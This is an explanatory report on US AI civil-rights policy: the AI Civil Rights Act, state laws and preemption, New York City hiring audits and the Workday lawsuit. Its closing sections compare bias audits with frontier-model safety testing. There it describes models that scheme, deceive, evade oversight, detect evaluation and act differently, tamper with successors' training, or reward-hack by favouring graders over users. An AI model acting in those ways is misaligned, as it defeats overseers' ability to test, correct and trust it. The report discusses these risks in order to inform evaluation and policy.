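The FTC, state attorneys general and individuals could all enforce the Act. A state could seek $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of the company's average annual revenue over three years, whichever is greater. For 100 violations by a company with average revenue of $500 million, the state could seek $20 million under the revenue formula, compared with $1.5 million under the per-violation one. An individual who won could receive three times their losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The $15,000 minimum matters for someone rejected for a hotel job, whose provable losses may be too small to interest a lawyer. Companies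 could not use arbitration clauses signed before the dispute to keep these cases out of court.

The Act would cover some government uses only indirectly. It defines a deployer as someone who uses an algorithm for a commercial act, which probably excludes a police department. The company that built the department's software would still have duties as a developer.

The bill has made no progress since its reintroduction. LegiScan's *US SB3308* (2025) lists the Senate version as pending in the Commerce Committee, with five sponsors, all Democrats. The House version is pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB6356* (2025). Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

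The Leadership Conference endorsed the 2024 bill, according to the media-policy group Free Press, while Bagchi was running the Center. It also endorsed the 2025 version, and its president, Maya Wiley, spoke in support of it in *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), published by Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office. Bagchi himself is not known to have endorsed the bill, and he does not appear in *Senator Markey's AI Civil Rights Act Endorser Quotes*, from Sen. Edward Markey's office. The bill closely matches what the Center asked for under him, but that does not show that he supported its specific penalties or the right to sue it would create.

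### State law and preemption

With Congress inactive, states have written most of the new rules. California's regulations on automated hiring took effect in October 2025 and make an employer's testing, or lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. A Texas law that took effect the same month requires proof of intent and leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

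Colorado went furthest with its 2024 AI Act, which required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination in consequential decisions, and which the state attorney general would enforce. The law never took effect in that form. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notice. The privacy group EPIC objected that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

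The larger threat to these laws is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In May 2025 a House committee advanced a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Center argued in a 20 May letter, sent through The Leadership Conference (2025), that Congress should not displace state protections when it had enacted none of its own. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer signed the letter, although Bagchi was still the Center's vice president. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium.

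Supporters of preemption object to the cost of following many different state laws. They argue that ending this "patchwork" would stimulate innovation, MeriTalk reported. The burden is real for a small developer, which might have to test the same hotel tool in several ways and write a separate report for each state. A larger rival can spread that cost over more customers. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws makes the same argument about start-ups. It also argues that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results to avoid differences between groups.

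The cost argument supports a single standard, but a moratorium with no federal rules would have ended the conflict between rules by removing the protection they provided. As for false results, forcing equal scores could make an accurate test less accurate, but some corrections, like the one to the health-care algorithm, reduce both bias and error.

The December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement that federal law implicitly preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, has said the president doesn't either. These actions can still discourage states, which would have to pay to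 defend their laws in court and could lose even more money in federal grants.

Congress could settle the question by statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would leave states free to regulate deployers and apply general laws. If the act covered the hotel tool, a state could still make the hotel chain audit the tool but might be unable to require the same of the developer, which knows far more about how the tool works.

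In July 2026, the coalition's letter to House Democrats asked for mandatory bias audits, disparate-impact liability and no preemption language. In August, the Center called for "a national standard" in The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup*. The two requests are compatible if the national standard is a minimum that states can exceed. The AI Civil Rights Act sets such a minimum, since it preserves duties under other federal and state laws.

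Trahan proposed a similar arrangement in November, called "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. It would give the Center most of what it wants, but companies would still face different rules in stricter states. Someone would also have to decide which laws are stricter. For example, a state might require audits for fewer groups than the federal law but impose much higher fines.

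The August statement cites a poll by the Center in which 75 percent of respondents supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. Support was 81 percent among people who expected AI to help them. This suggests the idea is popular, but the published figures do not show whether people would still support it if it led to higher prices or fewer products.

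### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but officials do little to enforce the law. Employers must have the tools audited every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tools. Enforcement began in July 2023, and fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation. The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly in an audit.

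Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18, or about 5 percent, and notices to applicants for 13. These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has decided that it doesn't apply, or uses no such tool.

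Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have published nothing after deciding that the law didn't cover its tool.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller's office found that the city's enforcement relied mainly on complaints, and that the city had received two in about two years. Staff at the city's 311 helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The shortage of complaints is consistent with Bagchi's 3 a.m. example.

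The AI Civil Rights Act would avoid some of these problems. A company that decided it didn't need a full audit would have to file its reasons with the FTC, which could question them. The penalties would also be far larger, and the agency could hire up to 500 more people. But the FTC would still have to read the filings, and the current FTC has attacked state laws on the same subject. The powers of state attorneys general and individuals to sue are therefore an important backup.

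### Private lawsuits

Private plaintiffs can already sue over AI hiring tools, and the best-known case resembles Bagchi's example of the 3 a.m. rejection. Derek Mobley, a Black job applicant over 40 with a disability, alleges that screening software from Workday steered him away from jobs at many companies. He says he once applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Mobley's case against Workday to proceed on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. Without that theory, a developer might argue that only the employer made the decision. In May 2025 the judge let Mobley seek out other applicants over 40 to join his age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

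Few people could bring such a case. Lawyers told Ottaway that plaintiffs need large amounts of hiring data and experts in both data science and workplace psychology, which even a large firm may struggle to afford. ACLU of Oregon notes that companies may also refuse to disclose their algorithms by calling them trade secrets. A plaintiff who wins a disparate-impact case under Title VII can get back pay and a change in the employer's practice but not punitive damages, so the reward may not justify the expense. Mandatory audits would give plaintiffs some of the evidence before they sue.

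### Voluntary adoption

In May 2025, Bagchi said that industry need not wait for Congress or the White House. He probably meant that companies should start before the law required it, not that voluntary action was enough. The Center had asked Congress for mandatory assessments and independent audits nine days earlier, and Bagchi had been a contact for the comments that called for contract penalties for AI vendors.

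Companies can begin voluntary testing immediately, and no court or president can preempt their decision. They can also show legislators that a testing requirement is practical, as Airbnb did by measuring a gap between groups and then narrowing it.

But the companies most willing to test are probably not the ones that most need to. A developer that skips the work can charge less, and a hotel choosing between two tools may not be able to tell which one is fairer. A company can also stop testing when money is short or the results are embarrassing, and an applicant harmed by its tool gains no right to an explanation or compensation. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law similarly argues that internal checks cannot replace independent audits.

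Voluntary testing can put a careful company at a legal disadvantage. If it finds a disparity and keeps using the tool, a plaintiff may obtain the results and use them against it, while a competitor that never tested has no such record. The AI Civil Rights Act would reduce that disadvantage by requiring every company to evaluate its systems. It would also exempt self-testing from the ban on discrimination, so a company could test a biased tool to find the problem without breaking the law.

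## Civil rights and AI safety in Bagchi's argument

In The Leadership Conference's press release for the Innovation Framework, Bagchi asked companies for safety as well as fairness, calling both "essential to ensuring products truly work for everyone". Researchers who study frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, often use "AI safety" more specifically, to mean preventing a model from helping someone build a weapon, for example, or from escaping its developers' control. Bagchi used "safety" to mean preventing more ordinary failures, and he is not known to have discussed the extreme ones.

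### What Bagchi means by "safe"

Bagchi did not define safety, but he treated it as necessary for a product to work. The Center makes the same argument at greater length in the Framework, saying that a system that judges people by identity instead of merit is inefficient as well as unfair because it may pick less-qualified candidates. The Center repeatedly uses the phrase "safe, effective, and fair" in the document without separating the three terms. *Building an AI Future That Is Safe for All of Us*, a 2024 Leadership Conference blog post that credits the Center's Frank Nolan rather than Bagchi, sets the standard that systems be "proven to be safe and effective before implementation", which would put the burden of proof on the company.

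The Framework's case study on medical transcription shows why safety matters in addition to fairness. If a doctor prescribes 15 milligrams of a drug and the software writes 50, the error could injure any patient. A bias test would find nothing wrong if the software made such errors equally often for every group. The Center for Civil Rights and Technology complains that AI companies advise against using generative AI in "high-risk domains" but do not actively monitor what customers do with it. It concludes that some uses in health care and policing are inappropriate because an error could injure or kill someone.

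The Framework also recommends Constitutional AI, a method from the frontier developer Anthropic. Anthropic writes down principles, has its model criticize and revise its own answers according to them, and trains the model on the results. The Center approves of building values into training instead of adding them afterward, and says the method "ensures" a safe product. That claim is too strong, since training can fail and the developer still has to test the model. The example also fits poorly with the Framework's first pillar, which is that AI built for one purpose is more reliable than general-purpose AI. Still, it shows that the Center under Bagchi saw at least some frontier safety work as compatible with its own aims.

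Bagchi does not mention catastrophic risk or loss of human control in any known statement. When he told listeners "don't be distracted" on The Leadership Conference's January 2024 podcast, he was talking about smaller companies that escape attention, not dismissing doomsday scenarios. The American Bazaar's reporter, not Bagchi, wrote that the harms he described "are not hypothetical concerns". The published description of his April 2024 episode of In AI We Trust? does not list extreme risk as a subject, though he may have mentioned it in the half-hour conversation.

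Bagchi had an obvious opportunity to discuss extreme risk in *Anniversary of AI Executive Order Renews Call for Action*, which he signed a year after President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The order covered extreme risks as well as discrimination. Senator Reed's office (2024) noted in a letter that it focused on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats and required testing guidance. Bagchi wrote only about the order's civil-rights side and its failure to reach private companies. As a civil-rights advocate, he had good reason to focus on his own field, so the omission is not evidence that he shared or rejected the concern about extreme risk.

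In the article, Bagchi argued against people who say safeguards hold back innovation, calling this "a false choice". He also wrote that Senator Markey's AI Civil Rights Act "establishes the very guardrails around AI we've been calling for". So he supported the 2024 bill in his own name, at least in general terms, although he is not on Markey's list of endorsers.

### Two kinds of pre-deployment test

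Frontier developers also test before release, but for different things. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside groups examine whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, evade oversight, help plan laboratory work or assist cyberattacks. The groups also tested for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| | Discrimination test | Frontier-model safety test |
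|---|---|---|
| What the tester examines | A system in a particular use, such as scoring hotel applicants | A general model that customers may use in thousands of ways |
| Harm sought | Unjustified differences between groups | Dangerous abilities, deception or resistance to control |
| Evidence of failure | A gap in results across many people | Sometimes a single dangerous answer or action |
| Who sees the results | The companies, plus regulators or the public where a law requires it | The developer and its chosen evaluators, who may publish part of them |
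| Who can stop release | The developer or deployer, or a court if the system breaks the law | Usually only the developer |

Suppose the hotel chain's interview tool runs on a general-purpose model. Safety testers try 500 times to get the model to help with a weapon, and it refuses every time. The chain gives the tool transcripts from 500 applicants in each of two groups, and the tool advances 40 percent of one group and 26 percent of the other, a ratio of 0.65. The safety testers could not have found this gap because they never asked the model to score an applicant. Even if the rates had been equal, the applicant test would not have shown whether the model would help with a weapon.

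The tests also need different statistics. Bias testers need a realistic pool of applicants, because each applicant's score might look reasonable alone and the gap appears only when someone compares all 1,000. Safety testers look for the worst answer a determined person could get, because one useful answer about weapons may be enough to cause a disaster. Even 500 refusals are limited reassurance. A model that gave harmful help in 0.6 percent of attempts would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of refusing all 500, and over a million similar attempts it would help about 6,000 times.

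General models create another problem for testers because they may detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which studies scheming, has worked with OpenAI on how a model's awareness of evaluation changes its behavior, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A traditional scoring formula gives the same result whether or not anyone is checking. A general model might detect that two interview transcripts differ only in the applicant's name, score them equally, and then treat real applicants differently. Apollo's work concerned alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, but the same problem could affect a bias test.

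People in both fields have found that testing the model alone is not enough. A hotel can make a fair-looking tool discriminatory by raising the cutoff score. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that many risks depend as much on a company's controls and procedures as on its model.

The two fields differ on when testing has to start. The hotel tool cannot harm an applicant until someone uses it to make decisions, so testing it shortly before public release would be early enough. But a frontier model might do serious damage while its developer is still using it internally, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor, so a test at that stage might come too late.

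### Present and future harms

Some human-rights advocates think the attention to extreme risk has done harm. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* argues that enthusiasm for generative AI moved the debate away from people already affected by automated welfare decisions and facial recognition. Its writers note that many signatories of a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training were building AI systems themselves. They call the current idea of AI safety a "distraction" from AI's unequal effects. They want governments to apply existing human-rights law, require impact assessments and ban some uses.

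The Leadership Conference took a milder position in 2023, before Bagchi joined. In comments to the White House science office, it called existential threats "speculative" and discrimination "concrete, imminent". Its evidence included a review of more than two million mortgage applications, in which approval algorithms were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones. But it also argued that dealing with present harms would help prevent "tomorrow's crisis".

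That is partly right. Rules on disclosure and independent auditing could serve both civil rights and AI safety, and regulators would gain experience with AI companies. But an agency expert at comparing mortgage approvals would still need different staff and methods to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

Safety researchers reply that some harms are too severe to address only after someone has been hurt. A lender can compensate a borrower and correct its formula, but people who lost control of a powerful AI system might be unable to correct anything. This argument resembles Bagchi's argument about hidden discrimination, since in both cases enforcement that begins with a complaint would start too late.

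The evidence for the two harms still differs, because researchers can count rejected borrowers, whereas the case for catastrophe requires a prediction. But the safety concern is less "speculative" than it was in 2023. Apollo Research reports that as training progressed, models increasingly put the preferences of the grader scoring their answers ahead of users' requests. That does not show how likely a disaster is, but it is an observed failure of control.

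Much of the dispute depends on whether attention to one harm comes at the expense of the other. The Just Security article gives no example of lawmakers dropping a civil-rights protection because they were worried about extinction. The Center for Civil Rights and Technology's *Snapshot*, which credits Bagchi as staff, describes protections that were dropped, apparently for a different reason. A 2024 draft of the American Privacy Rights Act would have required companies to assess algorithms used in consequential decisions, then either hire a certified independent auditor or send the assessment to a federal agency. Advocates feared that corporate pressure would remove these provisions, and lawmakers did remove them that June. The Center does not prove that companies were responsible, but it does not cite extreme risk as a reason. Biden's order had addressed both civil rights and extreme risk.

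Others reject the choice. In its July 2026 letter to House Democrats, The Leadership Conference (2026) compared discriminatory AI to other unsafe products, whose makers cannot escape liability by saying they meant no harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns on the dangers of frontier models, signed the letter. Bagchi's successor, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, told Hendrix (2026) in *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* that there was "a middle ground" between stories of AI as dystopia and as savior. Montoya-Boyer wanted a federal standard that would protect civil rights and workers and prohibit domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. These demands go well beyond discrimination, though they do not cover a model that escapes control.

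A few people work across both fields. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, is developing "thick alignment", which the Oxford podcast Accelerating AI Ethics (2025) introduced as a richer and more inclusive approach. Deborah Raji, a researcher known for work on AI audits, advises both the Center and Canada's AI safety institute. They seem to be exceptions. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) describe a March 2026 conference that brought AI researchers and company representatives together with civil-rights lawyers, nonprofit leaders and law professors. They write that the two groups "rarely engage with each other".

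### Outside evaluators at AI companies

In September 2026, frontier companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people there and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine that material and report on the risks.

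OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo will place six people at the company for four months to study whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them or their successors. They will look for signs of this in training, tests and OpenAI's internal use, and examine whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task.

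None of the assignments that METR, Apollo and Transluce have described involves comparing how models treat job applicants, borrowers or patients from different groups. This somewhat supports the worry that extreme risk gets more attention, at least at these companies. The omission also has a practical reason, since an evaluator at OpenAI cannot see what cutoff a hotel uses or whom it hires. But the evaluator could run matched résumés through a model before release, or check how OpenAI responds to reports of discrimination. Anthropic says it is talking to several more organizations, so it could add a civil-rights evaluator.

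Civil-rights groups might also want to copy some of the terms on which METR works with AI companies. METR's staff can study Anthropic from inside, whereas researchers investigating hiring tools in New York often could not tell whether an employer used one. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies have given METR access to their models, but it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Under the AI Civil Rights Act, by contrast, companies would pay their auditors.

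The secrecy would be harder to accept. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on redacted evidence, which may be enough to warn the public. But a rejected applicant would need the pass rates to bring a discrimination claim, so an evaluator who could publish only a conclusion would be of limited help.

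The arrangements are also voluntary. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced the company to admit them. But he argues that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo Research (2026) warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. The Center's supporters could say the same of a bias audit that a company is free to ignore.

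The civil-rights proposals for mandatory testing have the opposite gap. The audits in the July 2026 letter and the AI Civil Rights Act would test for discrimination in consequential decisions, but neither proposal would require a developer to test whether its model could help with a biological weapon or evade human control. If the hotel tool's underlying model had either capability, even a thorough audit could miss it.
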